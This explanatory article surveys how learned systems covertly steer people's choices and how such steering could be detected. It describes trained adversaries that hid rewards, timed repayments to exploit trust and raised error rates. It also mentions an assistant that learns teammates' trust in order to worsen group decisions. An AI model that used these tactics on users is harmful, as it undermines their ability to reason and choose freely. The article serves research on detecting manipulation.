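# Detecting covert steering of human behaviour by learned systems

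## What counts as covert steering?

Covert steering means moving a person's beliefs or actions towards a target while the target, or the means of reaching it, stays hidden from that person. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data or feedback, can do this. They include recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a user sees, and chatbots built on large language models. Such a system may come to steer people even if no designer asked for it. Detecting covert steering requires first deciding what to look for, and the everyday word, "manipulation", is hard to define.

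A small laboratory game shows why it is hard to say what counts as covert steering. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had 157 people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant that the choice had earned a reward, and a sad face meant that it had not. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could control only their timing. On average, people still chose the square the researchers had set as the target on 70 per cent of trials.

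The faces showed every payment accurately, and the player could pick either square at any time. Whether the program manipulated anyone depends on the definition of manipulation.

### Influence and its varieties

Influence, in the widest sense, is any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour, intended or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as influence intended to cause such a change and divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and supplies facts, reasons and evidence; it succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false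 beliefs. Coercion restricts the available options by force, and nudging changes how the options are arranged, known as the "choice architecture".

Suppose a bank's chat assistant moves a customer towards an investment fund. If it states that aim and lays out fees and returns for her to check, it persuades her rationally. If it invents a guarantee, it deceives her. Freezing her account until she buys would be coercion, and putting the fund at the top of a menu would be a nudge. The assistant could also wait until she mentions a fear of falling behind and then truthfully describe how much her neighbours have earned. That looks like manipulation, even though nothing it says is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

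Nudges are hard to place in these categories. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes a surgeon who quotes a 90 per cent survival rate because patients agree to the operation less readily when they hear of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The reply is that some bumping is inevitable on a crowded train, but this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door. Similarly, a recommender system always has to put some item first, but that does not settle whether the way it arrived at the order was innocent.

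The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The game with the squares clearly fits this definition, since the timing served a goal that the display did not reveal. It is less clear whether the game fits the DeepMind definition. Players drew sensible conclusions from real feedback, so their reasoning arguably worked as it should on an unrepresentative sample, but one could also say that the program exploited the way people learn from rewards.

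Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, and they argue that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm arises only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. They measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions move compared with a control condition. A chatbot that often flatters and frightens its users without changing their beliefs or actions scores high on propensity and low on efficacy. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, depends on whether significant harm has occurred or is likely.

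### Must manipulation be hidden, and must anyone intend it?

Philosophers disagree on both points. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum make the best-known case for hiddenness. They hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this definition fits misdirection and framing well but fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips poorly, because the target can hardly fail to notice them. One proposed fix, that only the manipulator's intention stays hidden, does not cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager has no secret intention.

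Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* adds a case from advertising against the view that manipulation must be hidden. Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why she sees more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk's deeper objection is that, on this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman has done nothing different.

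Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably a prerequisite. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire seems to fit neither category, since she does not assent and nobody has taken away her options. Klenk's argument against making covertness part of the definition of a manipulative *act* is strong. It has less force for a researcher who studies what happens to users, for whom whether they noticed is a separate fact worth recording. Klenk allows that a theory of manipulative action leaves open what it is to be manipulated.

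The dispute over whether manipulation requires intent bears more directly on machines. The encyclopedia reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get another person to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who showers inattentive relatives with gifts and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. An algorithm that tries out notifications, layouts and content and keeps whatever increases a targeted behaviour, such as time spent on a platform, may settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, though according to the encyclopedia many readers will probably dislike both answers. Others propose using "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blaming a designer who took too little care.

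*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a 2025 research agenda, points out that if manipulation requires an intention to trick, a system with no intentions is a false negative, however much its behaviour looks like manipulation. Klenk instead defines manipulation by carelessness, meaning that the manipulator aims at some behaviour and disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for it. A program that optimises clicks meets the second condition almost by construction, because its objective doesn't refer to reasons, but it remains open whether the program "aims" at anything.

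The notion of covert steering does not depend on how either dispute is resolved. It is close to the definition of AI manipulation used in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI system covertly moves a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Nagging and Zaire's case do not count as covert steering, but a system without a mind can still steer people covertly.

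### How training by reward can produce steering

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program produces an output, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that outputs leading to higher total scores become more likely. The designer writes the scoring rule, and the program learns through training how to score well.

The game with the squares has two kinds of reward. The player earns smiley faces. The program that hands them out, which Dezfouli and colleagues call the adversary, earns 1 each time the player picks the target square and 0 otherwise. Training increases the adversary's expected total over the whole game, within a limit of 25 smiley faces per square. A smiley face that gains the adversary nothing immediately can therefore be worth giving if it makes later target choices more likely. The code contains no instructions for misleading a person, so the steering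 is whatever pattern of smiley faces scored well in training.

Such training takes far more rounds than human volunteers could play, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary against a stand-in, the learner model, which they had fitted to other people's choices in an ordinary version of the game. The learner model is a recurrent neural network, which stores a state, a list of numbers that summarises the game so far. After each trial, it updates this state using the latest choice, the latest reward and whatever is on the screen, then uses the new state to compute a probability for each possible next choice.

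The same memory lets an adversary react to a person's choices. In closed-loop steering, the adversary uses the stored state, which those choices keep updating, to set the next reward. In open-loop steering, it fixes rewards without seeing what the person does. An open-loop schedule can still reflect a good deal of knowledge about people in general, because training can favour a sequence that works on most simulated players.

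### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort the definitions in this literature by four features, one of which is incentive. A system has an **incentive** for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram with arrows from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. If a path runs through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. The standard example is a recommender that maximises the sum of future clicks, since the posts it shows today can change the user's preferences and therefore what the user clicks on later. The time horizon matters because a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but might over many steps.

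The scoring rule alone does not show whether a system will steer people. A language model can learn manipulative phrasing just by imitating the novels and internet text in its training data. A system that is rewarded for steering may still not learn to do it, because it has too little data, training or capacity to find the highest-scoring strategy, or gets stuck on a mediocre one.

The second feature, **intent**, addresses that gap. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about a machine's mind or moral status. The definition is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that produces manipulative output by chance while exploring at random. There is no agreed measure of intent. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt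 if its actions had different effects. For example, if players began to avoid squares that had just paid, the test would be whether the adversary, after retraining, withheld payments from the target. Other tests require access to the system's own model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to read.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them. It is hard to say which kind of unawareness counts. A user may not know how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or that any system is operating. If not knowing how a system works were enough, nearly every modern recommender would count as covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a paper on the Act's key terms (2023), therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that can fail in particular cases.

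Judging **harm** requires values that measurement cannot supply. A tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless otherwise. Making organ donation the default raises registrations by exploiting inertia. Some people consider this beneficial, while others object that it overrides deliberation. A steering detector should therefore report what changed and how, and harm should be judged afterwards.

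### Three separate claims

A detector, meaning any procedure that takes evidence about a system and its users and returns a verdict on steering, may have to support three claims:

1. Effect: people behave differently from a baseline, which is what the same or comparable people do when the suspected steering is absent.
2. Selection: training or design picked the system's outputs because they produce that difference.
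3. Unawareness: the person does not know the target or does not know the means.

A canteen's ordering app can show how an effect on behaviour, selection for that effect, and users' ignorance of how the system works can each occur without the other two. Suppose the app lists dishes alphabetically, aubergine outsells everything, and a notice on the screen explains that dishes at the top sell better. Sales differ from those under a shuffled list, but nobody chose the order for that purpose, and the diners know about the effect. Now suppose the operator trains the app on simulated diners, rewarding it for every slice of cake sold, and announces this on the screen, but real diners ignore the cake. The app has been selected to sell cake, but the training has no effect on sales and is not secret. Finally, suppose the app shuffles the list and no diner understands how it works. Sales stay at the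 baseline and no reward favours any dish, so only the diners' ignorance is present.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Evidence of an effect depends on the baseline. The 70 per cent in the game is compared with 50 per cent, the share that equal payments would naively suggest; a stricter comparison would use people playing under randomly timed payments. Choosing a baseline is harder outside the laboratory, because people change anyway and a news feed that informs its readers ought to change their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues note that the absence of a recommender could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The size of the effect may depend on which one the researcher picks.

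In the game, the researchers knew that the adversary had been selected for steering because they wrote its scoring rule. Such a test bed, or controlled setting, is useful because the experimenter knows whether steering is present and can score a detector against that knowledge. An outsider studying a commercial platform usually can't see the scoring rule or the trained model, so a shift in users' behaviour could be accidental.

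Unawareness is hard to establish by asking people, although being able to ask makes it look like the easiest of the three to check. People may be wrong about how a system works, and even its designers may not understand the strategies it has learned. The question can also influence the answer, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Asking whether an app changed their behaviour therefore makes a yes more likely. A single yes or no also doesn't distinguish awareness of the system's aim from awareness of its methods. A shopper may know that a website is designed to sell her shoes but not that the discount appeared because she had hesitated over the price.

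## How did a trained adversary steer people's choices in the laboratory?

Dezfouli and colleagues set a trained adversary against people in three tasks, including the game with the two squares. In another, the adversary chose the order in which shapes appeared on a screen and scored whenever someone pressed a key at the wrong moment or failed to press it at the right one. In the third, an investment game, the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. The evidence on how far people's behaviour moved, and on whether anyone noticed, varies by task.

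### From recorded choices to a live opponent

The method starts with a record of people playing the task without an adversary. For the squares task, the researchers used the choices of 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had collected for a competition built on the same game. For the other two tasks, they recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small sums for short jobs.

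Next, they fitted the learner model to these records. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 80 per cent and 2.30 if it was 10 per cent. Fitting adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each new choice and reward change its state, until the total penalty over all people and trials is low.

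The models were tiny, with states of ten numbers for the squares, eight for the shapes and three for the investment game (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). The researchers kept them small to reduce the risk from covariate shift. An adversary may produce sequences of rewards that nobody meets in ordinary play, and a model fitted to ordinary play can predict badly on them. A small model is less likely to behave oddly outside the data it was fitted to.

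The researchers then froze the learner model, so its weights no longer changed. Its state still changed during a game, so a simulated player reacted to rewards as people do. But every simulated player began each game with the same habits, so the model could not grow wary after being misled for thousands of games, as a person presumably would.

The researchers then trained the adversary while keeping the learner model fixed. Before each trial in the game with the squares, the adversary can put a reward on both squares, only the target, only the other square, or neither. Its inputs are the learner model's state, the model's current choice probabilities, the trial number and the number of rewards already assigned to each square. A second neural network uses these inputs to estimate how much the adversary will score with each option from that point to the end of the game.

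These estimates begin as guesses, and the training method, deep Q-learning, corrects them after each trial. It moves the estimate for the option the adversary chose towards the score just earned (1 if the simulated player picked the target, otherwise 0) plus the highest estimate for the next trial. Over many games, this raises the estimates for early rewards that make later target choices more likely. The adversary usually takes the option with the highest estimate but occasionally takes one at random, which lets it find options whose estimates were too low.

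The software enforces the reward budget, so the adversary does not have to learn it. Once a square has had its 25 rewards, it gets no more. If the number of rewards a square has yet to receive equals the number of trials left, the software assigns it one on every remaining trial. The researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, scored each at nine points during training over 2,000 simulated games, and kept the adversary that produced the highest share of target choices.

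The adversary had finished training before any new people played against it. In these live games, the learner model made no choices and only tracked the person's choices so that the adversary could react to them. The adversary did not improve from one person to the next. A 2021 news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, can give the mistaken impression that the adversary was still learning from the participants as they played.

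### Two squares, 25 rewards each

Before turning to people, the researchers tested the method on Q-learners, artificial players whose workings they knew. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each square, adjusts it after every outcome and chooses the square with the higher estimate more often. The researchers fitted a learner model to the choices of 1,000 Q-learners and trained an adversary against that model, without giving the adversary the players' rule. The learner model chose the target on 73.8 per cent of trials and the real Q-learners did so on 73.4 per cent, so the adversary steered these simple players almost as well as the model it had trained against.

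The adversary got the 157 people to pick the target on 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76.4 per cent for the learner model fitted to human choices. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose choices trained the model may have differed from those who faced the adversary. Flaws in the model could also explain the gap. The researchers chose the adversary from 162 candidates by its score against the learner model, which favours candidates that exploit quirks of the model that people do not share. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

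The adversary raised target choices from a baseline of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent, or about 20 extra target choices in a game of 100. Donnellan (2021), in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, writes that the AI "was successful about 70% of the time", which is easily misread to mean that seven attempts in ten worked.

That calculation assumes that people without an adversary split their choices evenly. The 157 players had no comparison group recruited alongside them, but records from the 484 earlier players can be used to check this assumption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, used the same records as a human benchmark and found no significant preference for either option (t = −1.76, p = 0.07). With 484 people, that t-value corresponds to an average lean of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which cannot exceed four points on a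 scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Even a four-point lean would leave most of the 20-point effect unexplained.

### Rewards assigned and rewards seen

The budget makes the game look fair because the adversary must assign 25 rewards to each square. But players see only the result for the square they choose, so the budget doesn't determine how many of those rewards they see.

If all 25 of a square's rewards fall on trials where the player has a 50 per cent chance of choosing it, the player sees 12.5 of them on average. If they fall on trials where the chance is 10 per cent, the player sees an average of 2.5 and never learns of the other 22.5. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" rewards.

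Suppose a player picks the target 70 times in a game of 100 trials. The adversary places the target's rewards on trials where the player has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the target, and the other square's rewards on trials where the player has a 10 per cent chance of choosing that square.

| | Target square | Other square |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of choosing the square on those trials | 80% | 10% |
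| Rewards seen, on average | 20 | 2.5 |
| Times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Share of those choices that paid | 29% | 8% |

To this player, the target appears to give rewards more than three times as often as the other square. If the rewards had fallen at random, someone who picked the target 70 times would on average have seen 17.5 rewards there and 7.5 on the other square, a quarter of the choices of each. The evidence is distorted because the timing of the rewards is matched to the player's choices; a preference for one square would not distort it on its own.

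But the adversary has to make the player prefer the target square before it starts burning rewards. At the start of the game, the player is equally likely to pick either square, so they would find half of any rewards placed on the non-target square. In one simulated game, the adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target, then started burning the other square's rewards once the simulated player had settled on the target.

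The opening run uses up much of the target's supply of rewards, which is also limited to 25. After it, the adversary rewarded the target only on some trials, which kept rewards in reserve while hardly weakening the simulated player's preference. When the player strayed to the other square, the adversary used some of that reserve, briefly rewarding the target more often until the player came back.

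Another simulated player tended to alternate. After choosing the non-target square and getting nothing, it usually chose the target next. The adversary therefore put a reward on the non-target square on the trial right after each such visit, when the player was likely to switch back to the target. This tactic depends on closed-loop control, because a reward schedule fixed in advance could not be timed to the player's visits.

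The adversary trained against Q-learners instead spread a few rewards over the target in the first half of the game, which kept the probability of a target choice at around 70 to 80 per cent. It left most of the non-target rewards until late, when it also rewarded the target more often to offset any non-target rewards the player saw. In simulation, neither adversary did well against the opponent the other was trained on. The one trained on the human model got Q-learners to choose the target on 55.2 per cent of trials, and the one trained on Q-learners got the human model to choose it on 58.1 per cent.

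All these descriptions come from simulated games, so they show what works on the learner model. The researchers do not report how often each tactic occurred in the games with the 157 people. The 70 per cent result makes it likely that much of the strategy carried over, but it does not show which parts influenced people's choices.

Results from language models hint that players who tend to stick with one option are easier to steer. Zhang and colleagues had four models, all since superseded, play the game as a space explorer choosing between two planets, and trained a separate adversary for each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly stuck with one planet after an early reward and seldom switched after finding nothing. The adversaries raised their share of target choices from 57 to 93 per cent, 38 to 94 per cent and 62 to 95 per cent, respectively. GPT-3.5 switched more readily, though still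 less than people do, and its share rose from 30 to 68 per cent.

The final levels fit the tactics well. A player who settles on an option early and sticks with it when it goes unrewarded needs few further rewards and will rarely find the ones the adversary burns. The size of the shift fits less clearly, since GPT-3.5 moved by 38 points and GPT-4 by only 36, and four models are too few to settle whether it follows the same pattern.

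### More mistakes from the same shapes

The adversary had much less control in the second task. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see one shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see another, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90 per cent called for a press. The adversary could not change these proportions, offer rewards or alter the shapes. It could only decide when the 35 or so no-go shapes appeared, and it was rewarded for every mistake, whether a wrong press or a missed one.

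The adversary also worked open-loop. Its only inputs were the trial number and how many shapes of each kind had already appeared, so it had no information about whether the participant was alert or tired. The researchers trained it on simulated players, using a learner model fitted to data from 770 people who saw the no-go shapes in random order.

The 139 people who then faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order, a rise of 23 per cent that Donnellan rounds to "almost 25%". Across all 350 trials, the error rate rose from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the number of extra errors may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a bare task. That seems fair as a claim about the method, but the result would be a poor guide to what an adversary with more freedom could do.

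The adversary spread no-go shapes throughout the session but placed more of them towards the end. In the random-order data, people were more likely to press by mistake as the task went on, so late no-go shapes were more useful to the adversary. Packing all of them into the last few minutes would probably have failed, because people would then have had to stay alert only for a short stretch.

The 2.2 extra errors are less certain than the effect in the first task because the analysis included only people with fewer than 32 errors, in both conditions. This cut-off removes players who were not paying attention, but it is based on the same quantity that the adversary was trying to raise. If the adversary pushed someone from 30 errors to 33, that person dropped out of the results, and the average would understate the effect. The experiment also does not show how the adversary affects careless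 players.

The other feature is that the random-order players had to be recruited first, because training the adversary required a model of their choices. The paper does not describe randomly assigning people to the two conditions. If the later players were slightly less careful for some unrelated reason, that could account for part of a difference this small. The 20-point shift in the game with the squares would be much harder to explain this way.

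### Building trust and spending it

The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and decided how many to give to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the adversary could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount.

To fit the learner model, the researchers first recorded 232 people in a random condition. The trustee must have been the player acting at random, because a person was making the investments and the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues links to a demonstration of the game "with random repayments". The paper's name for the condition, "random investor", must be a slip. Random repayments make the data informative because nothing about the investor influences them. So when people invested more after a generous round, as they generally did, the generosity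 was the cause.

That response creates a dilemma for a trustee who wants to make money, because repaying a lot encourages larger investments but leaves the trustee with less from the current round. The researchers trained one adversary, MAX, to solve this problem. Its score in each round was three times the investment minus the repayment. A second adversary, FAIR, scored nothing until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings.

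MAX began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the final round, when there were no future investments to encourage. It also responded to each person's choices, repaying up to 75 per cent if an early investment was very low. For instance, if an investor risked 4 units, they would become 12 and the investor would get 9 back, a profit of 5. MAX would keep only 3 units from that round, but it might gain a much larger investment in the next.

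FAIR also started generously, but for a different reason. High early repayments raised investments to a level at which both players could finish a round with equal amounts, and investments under FAIR grew over the rounds. If the investor hands over fewer than 5 units, no repayment can make the round equal. With an investment of 4, the investor keeps 16 units and the trustee has only 12, even if it repays nothing. With an investment of 10, the trustee has 30 units, and repaying a third leaves both players with 20. FAIR repaid around 30 per cent in that situation.

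Dezfouli and colleagues tested MAX on 209 people and FAIR on 155. MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR, and FAIR had a smaller earnings gap than the other two. Both adversaries did slightly worse against people than against the learner model. The researchers conclude that the adversaries guided people's actions towards their objectives.

MAX's earnings alone do not prove that it steered people's choices. A trustee's income depends on how much people invest and how much of it the trustee keeps. The random trustee gave back half on average. If people invested 10 units every round whatever happened, the random trustee would keep an average of 15 units a round, while a trustee that always repaid 25 per cent would keep 22.5 without changing anybody's behaviour. It would be better to compare MAX with a trustee that repaid equally little overall but followed a fixed rule.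 If people invested more with MAX, the likely reason would be the timing of its repayments.

The case for steering in this game therefore depends on two results. The random condition shows that repayments affected how much people invested, and the record of play shows that MAX made large repayments when they could raise later investments and small ones when they could not. Together, these results are good evidence that MAX had a strategy for exploiting trust, but weaker evidence of how much trust the strategy created.

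*Learning to Lie* (2025) extends the idea to teams. Its AI assistant learns how its human teammates' trust develops and uses this knowledge to worsen the group's decisions.

FAIR was trained in the same way as MAX except for the scoring rule, so the same method can be used regardless of who benefits. The two players' combined earnings in a round are 20 units plus twice the investment, so an investor whom FAIR led to invest more could earn more as a result.

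### Stakes and awareness

The players had little to lose. All of them received 40 cents for taking part. The go/no-go task had no bonus and no penalty for mistakes. In the game with the squares, players earned one more cent for each smiley face, but with randomly timed rewards they would collect about 25 cents whichever squares they picked, so nobody had a reason to favour one square at the outset. People are easier to steer between two options they have no feelings about than against a settled taste or when switching would lose them something.

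The trust game comes closer to a choice with consequences, because each unit was worth a cent and an investor who kept everything would have earned two dollars on top of the fee. People still gave money to MAX, but this was a single short game, and playing with a stranger for cents may not resemble trusting an adviser with savings.

CSIRO quotes Dezfouli as calling the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering", while Donnellan describes the experiments as "limited and unrealistic situations". All three descriptions are defensible, because real people changed their behaviour, but in settings where one program controlled every reward, shape or repayment. The researchers have published the anonymised choices, so others can look for traces of the adversary in them. George, Iyer and colleagues attempt this kind of detection in *Attractor Inversion*, with choices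 from a two-option game and a go/no-go task.

The largest gap in the evidence is what the players knew. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports asking them whether they had noticed a pattern, suspected an opponent or guessed which square was the target. The paper says that the adversary burned rewards "without subjects noticing", but this refers to players missing a reward because they chose the other square. They could still have suspected that someone had rigged the game.

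The training did not reward secrecy either. A player's suspicion reduced the adversary's reward only insofar as it changed the player's choices, and the learner model could reproduce suspicion only if suspicion had shaped people's choices in the ordinary game. The adversary hid the non-target rewards because seeing them would have drawn players to the non-target square. If the screen had shown the outcomes for both squares after each trial, players would have seen all 50 rewards and the burning would have failed.

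How much remained hidden also depended on the task. Participants could not see a payment they had missed, and a slight bias in the order of 350 shapes would be hard to spot. In the trust game, the investor saw every repayment, so a fall from generous to stingy was obvious, but the plan behind the early generosity was not visible. Some investors may have worked out the plan by the middle of the game and others may never have done so, and the reported earnings do not show which.

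## Does steering require a learned model of the person?

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to the choices of hundreds of people before they trained their adversary. Other researchers have shifted people's choices about as much in the same kind of game with a short hand-written rule, and nearly as much with a list of rewards fixed before the game began. In a cooking game, an AI player learned to influence its partner from recordings of other people, without practising on a simulated person.

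A system can react to the individual facing it without containing any model, and one that uses a model of people in general need not react to that individual.

### A contest to steer strangers

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice influence people more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. They called the use of models "choice engineering" and the use of rules of thumb "choice architecture". Entrants had to get people to choose one option over another as often as possible, under the same rules as in the game with the squares.

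The static track took open-loop entries, each a complete list of rewards that was the same for every player. The dynamic track took closed-loop entries, each a program that set the next trial's rewards using the player's choices and rewards so far.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk and paired each with a single entry (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). Players earned the same small sums as those who faced the learned adversary. As results came in, the organisers sent more players to the entries that were doing best.

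### Designing a list in advance

The obvious fixed list puts all of the target's rewards at the start and all of the other option's rewards at the end, in the hope that early rewards create a lasting preference. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, a Q-learner, the simple artificial player, chose the target 55 per cent of the time with this list.

A designer with a model of the player can search for a better list. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ lists satisfy the rules (the square of the number of ways to place 25 rewards in 100 trials), too many for a computer to try them all. It can instead test one list on many simulated players, record how often they choose the target, alter the list and keep the changes that help. Q-learners chose the target 64 per cent of the time with the list that Dan and Loewenstein optimised for them, and 70 per cent of the time with a neural network that the pair trained to react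 to each choice.

CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) is a richer model that can replace the Q-learner in this search. On each trial, the simulated player may choose the option that has paid best after a similar run of recent outcomes, follow a recent trend in payoffs, repeat its last choice, or try an option at random. A search with CATIE finds the list that best exploits those habits, but the list works only as well as the model describes the player. Against Q-learners, a CATIE list drew 53 per cent of choices, fewer than the obvious list.

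CATIE seems to describe people better than it describes Q-learners. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) credits CATIE with the most effective schedule. The best fixed list drew roughly 65 per cent of people's choices to the target, an estimate based on the gaps that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between that list and their own entries.

Even so, designers without a mathematical model came close to the winning score. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of a pair of entrants describes how they built a fixed list from hunches. They clustered the target's rewards early on. They put some of the other option's rewards on the trials straight after these, where few players would find them because people seldom switch right after a reward, and left others until the end. Their best list reached about 64 per cent, not significantly different from the winner's score.

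### A pattern as carrot and stick

The same designers also entered the dynamic track, with a rule they named RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". The idea came from colleagues who tried out the fixed lists and kept saying they had worked out the logic, though there was none of the kind they imagined. The designers guessed that people enjoy feeling able to predict what comes next, and might stay with an option that gave them this feeling.

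RaCaS therefore rewards choices of the target at regular intervals. In the first 11 trials, it rewards every second choice. The interval then grows to three, four and then five choices, and shortens again over the last 40 trials. If the player tries the other option, the sequence stops until the player has gone back to the target and stayed there for a while. After ten choices in a row without a reward, RaCaS switches to an easier version of the pattern to win the player back.

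RaCaS must also assign 25 rewards to the other option, and it puts many of them on trials where the target is due to give a reward too. Suppose a player has noticed that every third choice of the target is rewarded, and her last two were not. She will probably choose the target again to confirm her theory and miss the reward on the other option. RaCaS saves the remaining rewards for the final trials. The learned adversary wasted rewards in much the same way, but it developed this strategy through training, whereas two people wrote the RaCaS rule.

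Across 262 players, RaCaS drew 69.8 per cent of choices to the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.16, meaning that the average shift from 50 per cent was 1.16 times the standard deviation between players. That implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so many players moved much less than the average and some much more. The entry had two almost identical versions, which scored 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky draw of players.

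Players found about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have found by choosing at random. Those who split their choices most evenly, choosing the target 40 to 60 per cent of the time, found 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Some of this difference comes from the end of the game, when rewards for the other option were plentiful and players who were still exploring could collect them.

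The result supports the RaCaS rule more strongly than the theory behind it. Players found about three-quarters of their rewards on the target while making 70 per cent of their choices there, so the target rewarded them slightly more often per choice than the other option. Someone who cared only about rewards would also have favoured it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or an aversion to risk. A direct test would keep the number of rewards the same and scramble the intervals.

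### Two winners of one competition

Two papers on the competition, both published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, reach conclusions that look incompatible. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that RaCaS, which is based on a qualitative idea about people, outperformed every other entry.

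Both can be right, because the competition had two tracks. A list built with a quantitative model won the track for fixed schedules. RaCaS won the track for programs that could react, and it also outscored the best fixed list by about five points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 8 points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other.

The dynamic track tested only the programs that people submitted, so its result does not show that hunches beat models whenever a program can react. A better model-based program might have won, and the natural candidate is the learned adversary, which drew 70 per cent of choices on the same kind of task.

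| Method | Source of knowledge about people | Reacts to the player | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed list | CATIE model | No | about 65% |
| Fixed list by the RaCaS designers | Rules of thumb | No | about 64% |
| RaCaS | Rules of thumb | Yes | 69.8% |
| Learned adversary | Neural network fitted to recorded choices | Yes | 70% |

The similar results in the last two rows don't establish whether RaCaS or the learned adversary steers players better. Nobody randomly assigned players to face one or the other. The two groups came from separate recruitment efforts, and Dezfouli and colleagues themselves suspected that a change of players had made their adversary less successful. Sampling error also makes the comparison uncertain. With 157 people in one experiment and 262 in the other, the true difference could be three or four points in either direction, assuming players varied as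 much in both.

The two fixed lists did worse than the reactive methods, which suggests that reacting to the player helps. But RaCaS also differs from a fixed list in its use of a pattern, so its five-point lead doesn't measure the value of reacting alone. The benefit of a learned model is harder to see in these figures, because a method that two people based on a hunch appears to have matched a neural network trained on thousands of simulated games.

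### Learning influence from recordings

Rules of thumb work well for a choice between two options. Influencing a partner in a busy kitchen involves many more possible moves, and people's mistakes there are hard to write down as rules or to simulate faithfully. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained an AI player directly on recordings of people playing together.

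The researchers used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in a small kitchen fill a pot with onions or tomatoes, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. They recorded pairs of people playing under the standard scoring, then changed the scoring. One new version gave double points for soup delivered by the AI player's human partner, and the other gave double points for soup made only with tomatoes. The human partners did not know about either bonus, so the AI player had to get them to act in ways they had no reason to prefer.

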